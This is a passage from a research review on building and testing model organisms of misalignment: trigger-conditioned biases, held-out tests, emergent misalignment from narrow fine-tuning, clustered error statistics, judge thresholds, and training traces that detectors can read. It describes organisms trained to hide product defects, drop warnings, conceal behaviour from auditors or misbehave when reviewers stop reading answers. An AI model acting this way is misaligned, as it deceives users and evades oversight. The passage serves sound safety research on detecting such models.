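where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{trig}}$ is a collection of prompts with the trigger and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of answers to prompt $x$ that count as the target behaviour. The term in brackets is 1 if the model gives such an answer and 0 if it doesn't, so $r$ is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears. The second rate, $r_c$, uses the same formula on counterfactual prompts, which lack the trigger. A good organism has a high $r$ and a low $r_c$. If $r$ is 90 per cent and $r_c$ is 85, the organism has learnt the behaviour but mostly ignores the trigger.

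The trigger and counterfactual prompts should differ only in whether the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues built organisms that answer medical exam questions with a bias linked to the patient's sex, age or race. One favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. For each bias, the two sets of prompts differ only in whether the case description contains the relevant feature, so differences in the difficulty of the cases can't explain a gap between $r$ and $r_c$.

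Some gap may be medically reasonable for this bias, because rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women. Researchers should therefore subtract the starting model's gap, as they would when measuring sensitivity to a system prompt. A clean control trained on the same cases with correct answers would also show whether training on medical questions changes the gap.

A large remaining gap shows that the organism responds to something in the trigger prompts, but perhaps only to the word "woman". Contrast items can test this too. One could describe a male patient and mention that the woman he lives with drove him to hospital. Another could avoid the word "woman" but state that the patient is pregnant. An organism that has learnt the intended trigger should show the bias only in the second case. For an organism triggered by a lack of oversight, researchers could compare "reviewers no longer read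 these answers" with "reviewers now read these answers".

Researchers can also withhold some instances of the trigger from training. Domingues and colleagues list several datasets that allow this. In one, a code in the prompt contains the number of a US president, and the training data omits the codes for Obama (044) and Trump (045). A model that responds correctly to those two has inferred how the codes work. Another dataset uses four dates as triggers in training and different dates in testing.

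### Does a new subject or a new task make the harder test?

Some direct evidence supports the earlier table's ranking of a new task above a new subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, with an aligned and a misaligned answer for each prompt. For instance, a misaligned summary of a warning about risky shares drops the warning and praises the shares.

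Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-14B on the misaligned answers from each of 12 combinations of task and subject, then tested each copy on all 12. Misalignment usually spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B showed a similar pattern. Advice and tutoring were close to each other, and Askin and colleagues suggest this is because both let the model tell the user what to do.

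The researchers could control similarity more precisely in an artificial language. Its prompts are sequences of invented steps. A subject determines which steps can follow one another, and a task is a rule for choosing which steps to repeat. Each task has two valid answers, such as the last step or the first, and they arbitrarily call one aligned and the other misaligned. They trained a small model from scratch on both kinds of answer, then trained it to give the aligned ones. Finally, they gave it only ten updates on misaligned answers for one task in one subject.

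| Task tested | Rise in misaligned answers across five subjects |
|---|---|
| The task from the final training | 84 to 93 points |
| Choosing by count (most or least) | 59 to 78 points |
| Choosing by position (first or last) | 28 to 39 points |
| Two less similar tasks | 11 to 21 points |
| One task with a different structure | About 0 |

Misalignment on the trained task was almost equal in all five subjects, including one that shared almost nothing with the training subject. This is clear evidence that a new subject can be a weak test. But the researchers defined the tasks and subjects, and nothing in this language is harmful, so the effect sizes may not carry over to ordinary text.

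The pattern in ordinary text has exceptions. In another experiment, Askin and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to copy the token probabilities of a teacher that was misaligned on medical tutoring. The student gave misaligned answers 65.2 per cent of the time on medical tutoring. The rate fell to 45.2 per cent when the subject changed to financial tutoring, but rose to 74.8 per cent when the task changed to medical advice.

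Prompts for medical advice may bring out misalignment easily. A student whose teacher was misaligned on sports summaries gave misaligned medical advice 22.2 per cent of the time, nearly as often as it gave misaligned sports summaries (24.5 per cent). A high misalignment rate on a withheld cell can therefore come from prompts that easily bring out misalignment, as well as from strong generalisation.

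Askin and colleagues estimate how much room each prompt leaves for a coherent but misaligned answer. A language model rated the prompts as high, medium or low without seeing any answers. "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" rated high, while a question about whether a grandmother's rules for cooking steak are correct rated low. Misalignment was generally more frequent on higher-rated prompts. Their broad test set has 240 prompts, 80 at each level, balanced across the four tasks. Held-out sets for a model organism need the same balance. Otherwise, a fall in misalignment from one set to the next may only mean that the later prompts left less room for it.

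Their split within each cell is weaker than a grouped split. They removed prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.92 to an earlier prompt and divided the rest at random, so looser rewordings of a situation could fall on both sides of the split. This could inflate the rate for the cell that a model trained on. It doesn't affect the comparison between a new subject and a new task, since both use cells outside that model's training data.

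For EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues exclude test items by subject. Let $E_b$ be all the test items for behaviour $b$, and let $\text{dom}(x)$ be the subject of item $x$. For a model fine-tuned on dataset $D$, the remaining test set is

$$E_{b,D} = \{x \in E_b \mid \text{dom}(x) \neq \text{dom}(D)\}.$$

The benchmark excludes test items on the same subject as a model's training data. A model trained on insecure code isn't tested on requests for malware, because failing there would only show that it had repeated its training. GPT-5 assigned each item to one of 15 subjects, with a majority vote where its confidence was low, and the researchers reviewed every label. They drop a behaviour for a dataset if fewer than 100 items remain after the exclusion. Two of the datasets train sycophancy or hallucination themselves, an overlap that excluding items by subject doesn't remove, so the researchers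 report those behaviours separately as checks that the training worked.

All models fine-tuned on one dataset face the same remaining items, which makes the models comparable. Scores for different datasets are harder to compare, because each dataset removes different items. The rule also allows a test item to share its task with the training data, and the grid results suggest that this often matters more than a shared subject. Many EMERGE items come from safety benchmarks that look quite unlike the training conversations, so they probably change the task as well, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. Researchers could label tasks too and keep only items where both differ:

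$$\{x \in E_b \mid \text{dom}(x) \neq \text{dom}(D)\ \text{and}\ \text{task}(x) \neq \text{task}(D)\}.$$

This would leave fewer items, so the benchmark would need a larger pool to start from.

### Holding out whole organisms

When researchers train a detector on many organisms, each organism counts as one example, however many answers or activations they collect from it. If activations from one organism appear in both the training and test data, the detector can recognise that organism without learning anything about misalignment. Researchers therefore have to hold out whole organisms, each with its clean control.

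A held-out organism may still be closely related to organisms in the training data. *AuditBench* has 14 behaviours with four organisms each. If researchers withhold 14 of the 56 organisms at random, there is about a 99 per cent chance that the training data includes at least one organism with the same behaviour as a given withheld organism. Researchers can group the organisms in several ways to prevent this overlap.

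| Withheld from the detector's training | Shortcut that still works |
|---|---|
| New answers from the same organisms | Recognise each organism |
| Single organisms | Recognise the subject of a behaviour, such as Russia |
| All organisms with one behaviour | Recognise a trace of the training method |
| All organisms made by one training method | Recognise changes from one particular starting model |
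| All organisms from one starting model | Recognise something common to deliberately built organisms |

Holding out behaviours would miss a trace such as the imaginary user replies in *AuditBench*'s KTO organisms. Organisms with different behaviours shared this habit, so a detector that learnt it could do well on a behaviour absent from its training data. Its score would fall only when researchers tested it on organisms without KTO concealment training.

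In their maze study, Brown and Young apply this kind of split to a related problem, predicting an agent's preferences from its training history. They used 298 agents that had trained on one goal or on two in sequence. Their method simulates how ten hidden variables change during training, with 57 parameters shared by all the agents. They first withheld a random quarter of the training histories. They then fitted the method to agents with one stage of training and predicted the preferences of agents with two. Finally, they fitted it to agents trained with only the goal object in the maze and predicted the preferences of agents trained with a distracting object as well. The method predicted better than all the alternatives in each case.

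Holding out a random quarter is the weakest of these tests, because many of the two-stage agents began as copies of the same 12 one-stage agents. Withholding a whole type of training is closer to using a detector on a model trained with a new recipe. Even on that test, a version of the method that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well as the full method, so success on two-stage agents isn't strong evidence that the method captures how one stage affects the next. Each agent also had only one random seed.

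### When a held-out test fails

When an organism fails on a withheld instance, it has often learnt a narrower objective than the researchers intended rather than memorised its training data. A thousand examples of hidden defects fit the narrow objective "hide defects" as well as they fit the broader objective "raise sales".

Researchers can use the graded test sets to distinguish memorisation from a narrow objective. An organism that memorised its scenarios should fail on all new ones, while one that learnt to hide defects should succeed on new defects and fail only on the kettle. The second organism is still useful, as long as researchers describe it as one that hides defects and don't claim that a detector which catches it can catch a sales motive.

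But researchers could use this explanation to dismiss any failure. If the organism fails on insurance, they can say its objective was about electrical goods, and if it fails on vacuum cleaners, they can say it was about laptops. An objective narrowed to hiding 40 particular defects would be no different from memorising them. Researchers should therefore state how broad the objective is before training. If they adopt a narrower description afterwards, they should write new scenarios that fit it and check that the organism passes them.

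A poorly chosen test can also miss real generalisation. Domingues and colleagues trained models on one set of wrong mathematical answers. The models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, but on EMERGE's larger test their rate of deception rose 0.31 of the way from its starting value to the maximum. A researcher who used only the eight questions would have concluded that the training had not affected behaviour outside mathematics.

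The organism may also lack the ability to do what the test requires. In the artificial language, Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more widely from tasks that the model had already learnt well, although they compared only six tasks. For the shop organism, the group can put the objective in the starting model's system prompt and run the same test. If the prompted model pushes the more expensive kettle and the trained organism doesn't, the organism is unlikely to have failed because it lacked the ability. If neither does, the test can't show whether the organism learnt the objective.

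## How many objectives, prompts and training runs does a study need?

Hundreds of held-out prompts can still provide little evidence about whether an organism learnt an objective. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, tested five withheld biases with about 100 prompts each. An organism that adds chocolate to one recipe will probably add it to the next, so each further recipe provides less new information. The 500 or so answers show quite precisely how the organism handles those five biases, but for predicting whether it would exploit a sixth, the effective sample size is closer to five than to 500.

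### Why extra prompts stop helping

Prompts that test the same objective form a cluster, a group of observations with related results. Clustering increases the variance of an estimated rate by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per objective and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two prompts that test the same objective. If $\rho$ is 0, prompts for one objective are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, the organism shows the behaviour on all of an objective's prompts or on none. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate.

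The table applies this to an invented organism with a behaviour rate of 50 per cent and $\rho = 0.3$.

| Held-out objectives | Prompts for each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 30.7 | 16 | 12 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 300.7 | 17 | 12 points |
| 50 | 10 | 3.7 | 135 | 4 points |

The first and last designs both use 500 prompts, and treating those prompts as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points for either. Using ten times as many prompts for the same five objectives barely improves precision, because the effective sample size can't exceed 5/0.3, or about 17.

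The value 0.3 is an assumption, but an ordinary benchmark gives a similar figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors with and without clustering for MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large, a design effect of about 3.5 (the square of the ratio), which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05.

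Once researchers have results, they don't need to guess $\rho$. Miller's clustered standard error comes directly from the scores:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2},$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on prompt $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $n$ is the total number of prompts. The inner sum adds up one objective's deviations from the average before squaring them. Deviations in the same direction therefore accumulate, while unrelated ones mostly cancel.

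With five objectives, this estimate depends on only five sums, so it is itself unreliable. *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars for language model tests, advises against the usual normal approximation for fewer than a few hundred datapoints. The t-distribution, which allows for small samples, gives the five-objective design in the table a 95 per cent interval of about ±34 points. With fifty objectives, the interval is about ±9 points.

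Researchers need the correction only for claims about objectives they didn't test. If they only want to know how often an organism exploits five named biases, more prompts for each bias do help.

Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Sampling only one answer per question is also risky. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for clustered and paired comparisons, notes that when the same model is evaluated twice, its scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

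For emergent misalignment, the differences between questions are probably large. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment varies across questions, and that a model's activations on a question before the harmful training help predict its later score on that question. More answers to the same questions can't average out such differences. If $\rho$ is again 0.3, then 150 answers to each of the eight standard questions, 1,200 in all, have an effective sample size of 26. The choice of questions also affects comparisons between datasets. Domingues and colleagues found that 21 per cent of pairs of training datasets ranked in opposite orders on the eight questions and on their own much larger test.

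### Testing an organism against its control

The simplest paired test is the sign test. Researchers give the organism and its clean control the same prompts, calculate both rates for each held-out objective, and count the objectives on which the organism has the higher rate. If the misaligned content had no effect, each model would be equally likely to come out ahead on any objective, as in a coin toss. The probability that one model wins on all five of five objectives is then

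$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625.$$

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided by including the case where the control always wins. If the organism wins on all six of six objectives, $p$ is 0.031. A study with only five objectives can't reach the conventional 5 per cent threshold, however large the gaps are and however many prompts the researchers use. If the organism loses on one objective, the study needs at least nine objectives in total.

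The shop group in the previous section withheld two of its eight tricks for cheating customers. Even if its organism beats the control on both, $p$ is 0.5. The group has ten scenarios for these two tricks, but they aren't ten independent tests because five share each trick. The group could instead train four organisms, each with its own control and a different pair of tricks withheld. Each trick would then be held out once, and eight wins would give a $p$ of 0.008. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the four organisms would share much of their training data.

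*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) has data suited to a sign test, although it compares organisms with their starting model and not with a control. It tests whether training made a misaligned answer more probable relative to an aligned one in three organisms, trained on medicine, finance and sport respectively. For each organism, training had this effect on nine of ten validation pairs, which gives a $p$ of 0.021. The results don't amount to thirty independent checks, because all three organisms were tested on the same ten pairs, and the medical organism had generated the answers.

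A paired t-test uses the size of each gap, which the sign test ignores. Nutter and colleagues used one to compare grafting with direct SDF, counting each of their four behaviours as one observation. With four observations, a sign test can't give a $p$-value below 0.125. The t-test gave a $p$-value below 0.001 for grafting's advantage in separating real from made-up entities, because the advantage was large and similar for all four behaviours. But they don't mark even an average gap of 32 points as significant for the strength of the target behaviour on Llama. The t-test also assumes that the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, and four gaps are too few to check this.

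Researchers can plan the number of objectives in advance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gap $\delta$ at the 5 per cent level, Miller's formula reduces to

$$J = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $J$ is the number of objectives and $s$ is the standard deviation of the organism–control gap across objectives. If $s$ is 30 points and the group wants to detect a gap of 20, it needs about 18 objectives, plus about two more to correct for the small sample.

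### How much of the behaviour carries over

A sign test can show that an organism misbehaves more than its control on new objectives, but not how much weaker the behaviour is there than on the training objectives. A difference of differences estimates this:

$$G = (O_{\text{held-out}} - C_{\text{held-out}}) - (O_{\text{training}} - C_{\text{training}}),$$

where $O$ and $C$ are the behaviour rates of the organism and the control.

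As before, subtracting the control's rate removes the effect of training without the misaligned content. It also removes differences in how readily the two sets of prompts bring out the behaviour in any model. Subtracting the second bracket then accounts for how strongly the model shows the behaviour on familiar objectives, which leaves the change due to the objectives being new.

Suppose an organism misbehaves on 90 per cent of prompts for its training objectives and 60 per cent of prompts for held-out objectives, while its control misbehaves on 5 and 20 per cent. The organism's rate falls by 30 points, but the gap between organism and control falls by 45, so $G = (60-20)-(90-5) = -45$. The organism's rate alone understates the loss because the control misbehaves more often on the held-out prompts.

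A $G$ near zero could mean that the behaviour carried over fully or that the organism learnt nothing, so researchers should also report both bracketed terms. The prompts for the training objectives should also use new scenarios. Otherwise, the organism's memory of old scenarios raises the second term, and $G$ overstates how much of the behaviour failed to carry over.

To find the standard error of $G$, researchers calculate one organism–control gap per objective and combine the two groups:

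$$\text{SE}(G) = \sqrt{\frac{s_H^2}{J_H}+\frac{s_T^2}{J_T}},$$

where $s_H$ and $s_T$ are the standard deviations of the gaps among the $J_H$ held-out and $J_T$ training objectives. If a study has 50 training objectives and 5 held-out ones, nearly all the uncertainty usually comes from the 5.

### How much training runs vary

These calculations treat the trained models as fixed, so they can't show whether the results would hold if researchers retrained the organism with a different seed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of insecure and secure code, the gap in misalignment was significant for two of the 12 open models with one seed and for five with the other. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was 0.99 on a ten-point scale with the first seed and 2.06 with the second.

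Some results are much more stable. When Nutter and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B on one behaviour with three seeds, grafting's advantage in separating real from made-up entities stayed between 37 and 44 points. Three seeds are plenty for an effect that large. But in the three-seed comparison of target behaviour described earlier, grafting and direct SDF differed by only about 1 point on average, with a 95 per cent interval extending more than 20 points either side.

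The table shows how four recent studies divided their effort.

| Study | Behaviours or training datasets | Training runs per condition | Judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Insecure code, with a check on medical data | 2 | 1, compared with a second on 100 answers |
| Domingues and colleagues | 13 datasets | 1 | 2 |
| Nutter and colleagues | 4 *AuditBench* behaviours | 1, and 3 for one behaviour | 1 |
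| Szablewski and colleagues | 3 harmless quirks | 1, and 3 for one quirk | 1 for the strength of the quirk |

Although the last row includes 61 directly trained organisms, a claim about new quirks rests on only three. Domingues and colleagues have broader coverage but no repeated runs. They report an interval of 0.213 to 0.225 for Gemma-3-12B's average misalignment shift, and warn that such intervals reflect only the choice of test items. Averaging over 13 datasets reduces the variation between runs, but the intervals don't show how much remains.

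To decide whether to add training runs or objectives, researchers can compare two sources of variance. With enough prompts for each objective, the variance of the average organism–control gap is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{obj}}^2}{J},$$

where $R$ is the number of matched pairs of runs, $J$ is the number of held-out objectives, and the two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations between runs and between objectives. Suppose these are 8 and 30 points. With five objectives, going from one pair of runs to five lowers the standard error only from 15.6 to 13.9 points. With fifty objectives, the same four extra pairs lower it from 9.1 to 5.5.

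### How the judge and the threshold change the rate

Researchers commonly have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, scored the same answers in several ways. The answers came from two models, one trained on a legal dataset from earlier work on emergent misalignment and the other on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences.

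| Training data | Judge | Score used | Misaligned if 30 counts | Misaligned if 30 doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | Most probable | 42.0% | 26.9% |
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Aesthetic | GPT-4o mini | Most probable | 9.6% | 3.7% |
| Aesthetic | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Aesthetic | GPT-5 mini | Single score | 12.9% | 8.0% |

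The 15-point difference in the first row comes entirely from answers that scored exactly 30. The weighted average weights each possible score by the probability that the judge gives it, so it is rarely a whole number. This solves the boundary problem, but the rates still depend on the judge. With the stricter boundary, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini more than doubled the aesthetic model's rate. Gupta and colleagues recommend stating the boundary rule and treating the rates as relative measures.

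Weighted scores can also be wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a judge that writes numbers as separate digits, so an average over its first token would treat a score of 85 as 8. Researchers should check how their judge splits numbers into tokens before using weighted scores.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Schreiber and Goldstein's judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the same score 94 per cent of the time when it rated an answer a second time. Its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini was only moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

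The direction of an effect often depends less on the scoring threshold than its size does. Africa and Mani applied five thresholds between 20 and 40 to 509,453 scored answers, and the direction of change was consistent in more than 96 per cent of their 75 treated runs at every threshold. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which averages three seeds per experiment, found the same pattern before and after fine-tuning at thresholds from 50 to 90.

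Changing the threshold cannot correct a judge that measures the wrong thing. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several ordinary datasets and sampled 15 answers to each of 48 questions. The standard judge prompt counted some answers as misaligned because the model replied with a database query or drifted into fiction, as its training data had taught it to. The measured misalignment rates fell when Hao and Andrews described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore such answers.

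Jan Betley, who worked on the original judge prompt, replied that it matters whether researchers are asking if emergent misalignment exists or how strong it is. A few clear examples, read by a person, can show that it exists, and it then makes little difference whether the rate is 5 or 15 per cent. To claim that one model is more misaligned than another, researchers have to rule out that the first merely reproduces the style of its training data more often.

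## How does the way an organism is built distort what is later found in it?

Hao and Andrews corrected their misalignment rates by giving the judge better instructions, but that doesn't help when the organism itself is flawed. Training can damage a model so that its confusion looks like misalignment. It can also leave traces that reveal the behaviour, so that a detector works on the organism but would miss the same behaviour in a model that developed it during ordinary training.

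### Damage that a knowledge test misses

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal 2026 note from a team at Arcadia Alignment, compares existing organisms with their starting models. The organisms come from *AuditBench*, from work on emergent misalignment, and from a project that gives models a character, such as poetic or loving. Most still did well on MMLU, but they did considerably worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and they gave ordinary web text a higher perplexity. No organism stayed close to its starting model on every test.

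People who build model organisms seldom check for this kind of damage. Wang and colleagues surveyed eleven earlier works and found that four report a test of general knowledge and none fully reports on chat quality.

The Arcadia team also measured preference coherence, the score that Nutter and colleagues used to compare grafting with direct SDF. The method comes from a 2025 paper, *Utility Engineering*. Researchers ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fit an average value $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

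$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If both spreads are 1, a difference of 2 between the averages gives a probability of 0.92, and a difference of 0.2 gives 0.56. A model with many differences of the larger size has firm preferences, while one with mostly small differences is close to tossing a coin. The coherence score runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean firmer preferences.

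Almost every organism scored well below its starting model. Scores fell for emergent-misalignment organisms of every size, but fell less when the starting model had little coherence to begin with.

This loss can distort a study in either direction. Suppose researchers test an organism on dilemmas with one safe and one harmful option. A model that chooses almost at random picks the harmful option about half the time, which looks like serious misalignment if the starting model rarely does so. If the researchers instead look for consistent choices as evidence of a goal, the same model seems to have none, whatever its training taught it. A model that always picks whichever option comes first will also look indifferent if researchers present each pair in both orders and average the results.

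The Arcadia team had no clean controls, so the damage may come from fine-tuning in general rather than the misaligned content. In Nutter and colleagues' midtraining experiment, the control lost nearly as much coherence as the organism.

The team also found broken reasoning in an *AuditBench* organism that defers to users. Its starting model, Qwen3-14B, writes out its reasoning in a marked block before answering. Qwen3-14B used the block correctly every time, but the organism did so only 56 per cent of the time. In its other answers, the organism filled the block with stray fragments, such as the Chinese word for law enforcement, or skipped it. An auditor looking for hidden motives could easily take this for concealment.

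One of *AuditBench*'s developers gave a simpler explanation in the comments. They had trained the Qwen organisms on a chat template without reasoning blocks, because an organism that reasons aloud is harder to train to keep a secret. This fits the Arcadia team's finding that the organism still seemed able to reason when forced to use the block. Another commenter had seen similar damage after training reasoning models on answers with empty reasoning, and had once destroyed Qwen3-32B's ability to reason by training all its weights this way. Training adapters instead damaged the reasoning in some cases but not others.

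### Is "fried" too strong?

Another commenter thought the coherence result might point to something real but found the rest of the evidence weak. In their view, perplexity on web text is a poor measure for a model trained to chat. The losses on MMLU were small except in models with poetic, humorous or flattering characters, which they would not expect to answer exam questions plainly. They said the same of following precise instructions. They also expected a model pushed hard towards goodness to refuse a little more. The only one of these results that surprised them was a fall in instruction-following in a Llama 3 8B model trained for goodness.

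One commenter argued that the organisms are worse assistants than before because their builders wanted something other than an ordinary assistant. The commenter accepted that the organisms' quirks are too conspicuous for testing auditors, but saw no problem with using them to study extreme characters or emergent misalignment.

The reply is persuasive for the poetic model but less so for *AuditBench*, whose organisms should pass for normal assistants until an auditor finds the hidden behaviour. It also seems to excuse too much in studies that compare rates of emergent misalignment, because a loss of coherence changes which answers count towards the rate.

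### Traces on unrelated text

An organism can be fully coherent and still be too easy to catch. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, published in October 2025, shows how little a detector may need. The researchers ran an organism and its starting model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the organism's training. They recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position $j$:

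$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{organism}}_{j}(x_i)-h^{\text{start}}_{j}(x_i)\right),$$

where $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at position $j$ of passage $x_i$ and $N$ is 10,000.

Researchers then turned the difference $\bar\delta_j$ into words in two ways. In Patchscope, they inserted it into a prompt that has the model repeat tokens, and read off the tokens with the highest predicted probability. For an organism trained on false facts about baking, these included "Culinary". In steering, they added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated request. When they steered a model that had learnt a preference for cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

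To test how much these readings reveal, the researchers gave them to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out and describe what each of 33 organisms had learnt. They compared it with agents that could only chat with the organism and its starting model. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to both models | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
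|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The difference is large, but the agent can score a 2 by identifying only the general topic, such as baking. For a model trained on bad medical advice, it could get a 2 by mentioning medicine without noticing that the advice was bad. A clean control trained on good medical advice would probably contain traces of medicine too. Researchers who test such a detector should therefore also run it on the controls and count the false alarms.

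The traces seem to come from narrow training in particular. The researchers found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. For five sets of false facts, they also compared organisms with the *pretrained* version of the model, so the difference included all post-training. The agent still identified the false-fact training about as well, which means that a small amount of narrow training at the end had left a clearer mark than the developer's earlier post-training.

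To test how much unrelated text it takes to weaken the trace, the researchers kept 40,000 training documents and added up to 80,000 pieces of web text. Adding just one piece for every ten documents clearly weakened the trace, and with equal amounts of each, no agent's average score exceeded 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed nearly all of the trace but also made the model believe the false facts less. Training on fewer documents had the same drawback. The researchers recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the organism still learns its objective.

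### Seven ways to build the same quirk

If how strongly an organism has learnt a behaviour affects how easy it is to read, a comparison of training methods has to hold that strength constant. Szablewski and colleagues did this for 61 organisms, each with about a billion parameters. Their quirks were the preference for Italian food, a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations, and a belief in eight false facts about baking, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F.

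Six of the methods trained finished models with transcripts, documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeated the preference-training stage of the open model OLMo 2 and introduced the quirk there. Changed or added examples made up less than 2.5 per cent of that stage's 378,301 preference pairs. The resulting quirk is closer than those from the other six methods to one that a developer's own data might produce by accident.

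The matching worked as follows:

1. They trained the integrated organism and measured how often it showed the quirk on prompts that should bring it out.
2. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data for the other six methods until those organisms showed it about as often on validation prompts.
3. They measured all the rates again on 435 new prompts, and checked 1,000 unrelated prompts for leaks.
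4. They had a language model that didn't know the quirk read ordinary answers and guess what was unusual, and excluded organisms that gave too much away.

On the new prompts, most organisms were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. OLMo's document-trained baking organisms were below that range, at 24.4 and 23.4 per cent compared with 30.6 per cent for the integrated organism. Two submarine organisms in a supplementary set were above it, at 80.5 and 80.7 per cent compared with 73.6. In the last step, the researchers removed OLMo's document-trained submarine organisms because their ordinary answers revealed too much. For consistency, they also left out the Gemma versions and the students copied from either.

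A margin of 6 points allows large relative differences when a behaviour is rare. The original OLMo model already favoured Italian food on 3.0 per cent of the relevant prompts. One organism reached 9.2 per cent and another 14.5. These rates are only 5.3 points apart, but training had added nearly twice as much of the behaviour to the second organism. Both rates are also low for testing a detector.

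Even at similar rates, some organisms' quirks were far easier to identify than others. The table shows how often an investigator identified the quirk using an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

| How the organism got its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of the methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Copied from a transcript-trained teacher | 28.9% |
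| Copied from a document-trained teacher | 21.7% |
| Copied from a teacher trained with DPO after post-training | 6.0% |
| Copied from an integrated DPO teacher | 4.8% |

Organisms trained with integrated DPO were also among the hardest to read by steering. With the logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely words, the integrated organism for Italian food was not among the hardest. Apart from the low readability of integrated DPO organisms, the ranking of methods often changed with the quirk, the starting model and the tool.

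Copying produced hard cases without repeating a whole post-training stage. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves traces partly because its data is written in an unnatural style. A student instead learns only from its teacher's answers, which contain the quirk but are written in the teacher's usual style. They didn't test this explanation separately, but another result fits the idea that the data matters. Submarine organisms trained on fully synthetic data were consistently harder to read than those trained on adapted conversations.

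Adding unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it made the quirk clearly harder to identify in two cases, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, a small addition was enough to weaken the trace. Matching may explain part of the difference. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the behaviour was about as frequent with the extra data as without it, whereas mixing in the earlier experiment also weakened the false beliefs somewhat. The studies also used different tools, so this explanation remains untested.

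Random variation in the order of the training data doesn't seem to explain the large differences between methods. Training the baking organisms with three different data orders changed their readability very little. However, those organisms were already hard to read, which left little room for variation, and the researchers did not repeat this test for the other quirks. The comparison also matches the methods on behaviour but not on training budget, so a method that needed a higher learning rate to install the quirk may have left a clearer trace for that reason alone.

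### Three criteria and a way back towards the starting model

Builders need to check an organism for damage and for obvious traces of its training, since either makes it a poor test. *How to train your model organism* (Wang et al., October 2026) proposes three criteria. An organism should show its target behaviour when, and only when, the trigger is present. It should keep the knowledge and chat quality of its starting model. Its reasoning and activations should also look natural, meaning that they resemble the starting model's on ordinary tasks.

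For natural reasoning, a judge model sees a few worked mathematics answers from each model and has to tell which of the two wrote a new one. If the judge is right a share $d$ of the time, the score is

$$\min\big(2(1-d),\,1\big).$$

The organism scores 1 if the judge does no better than guessing, and 0.5 if the judge is right 75 per cent of the time. To test for natural activations, the researchers take the activation differences on web text described above and count how many of the resulting words relate to the training objective.

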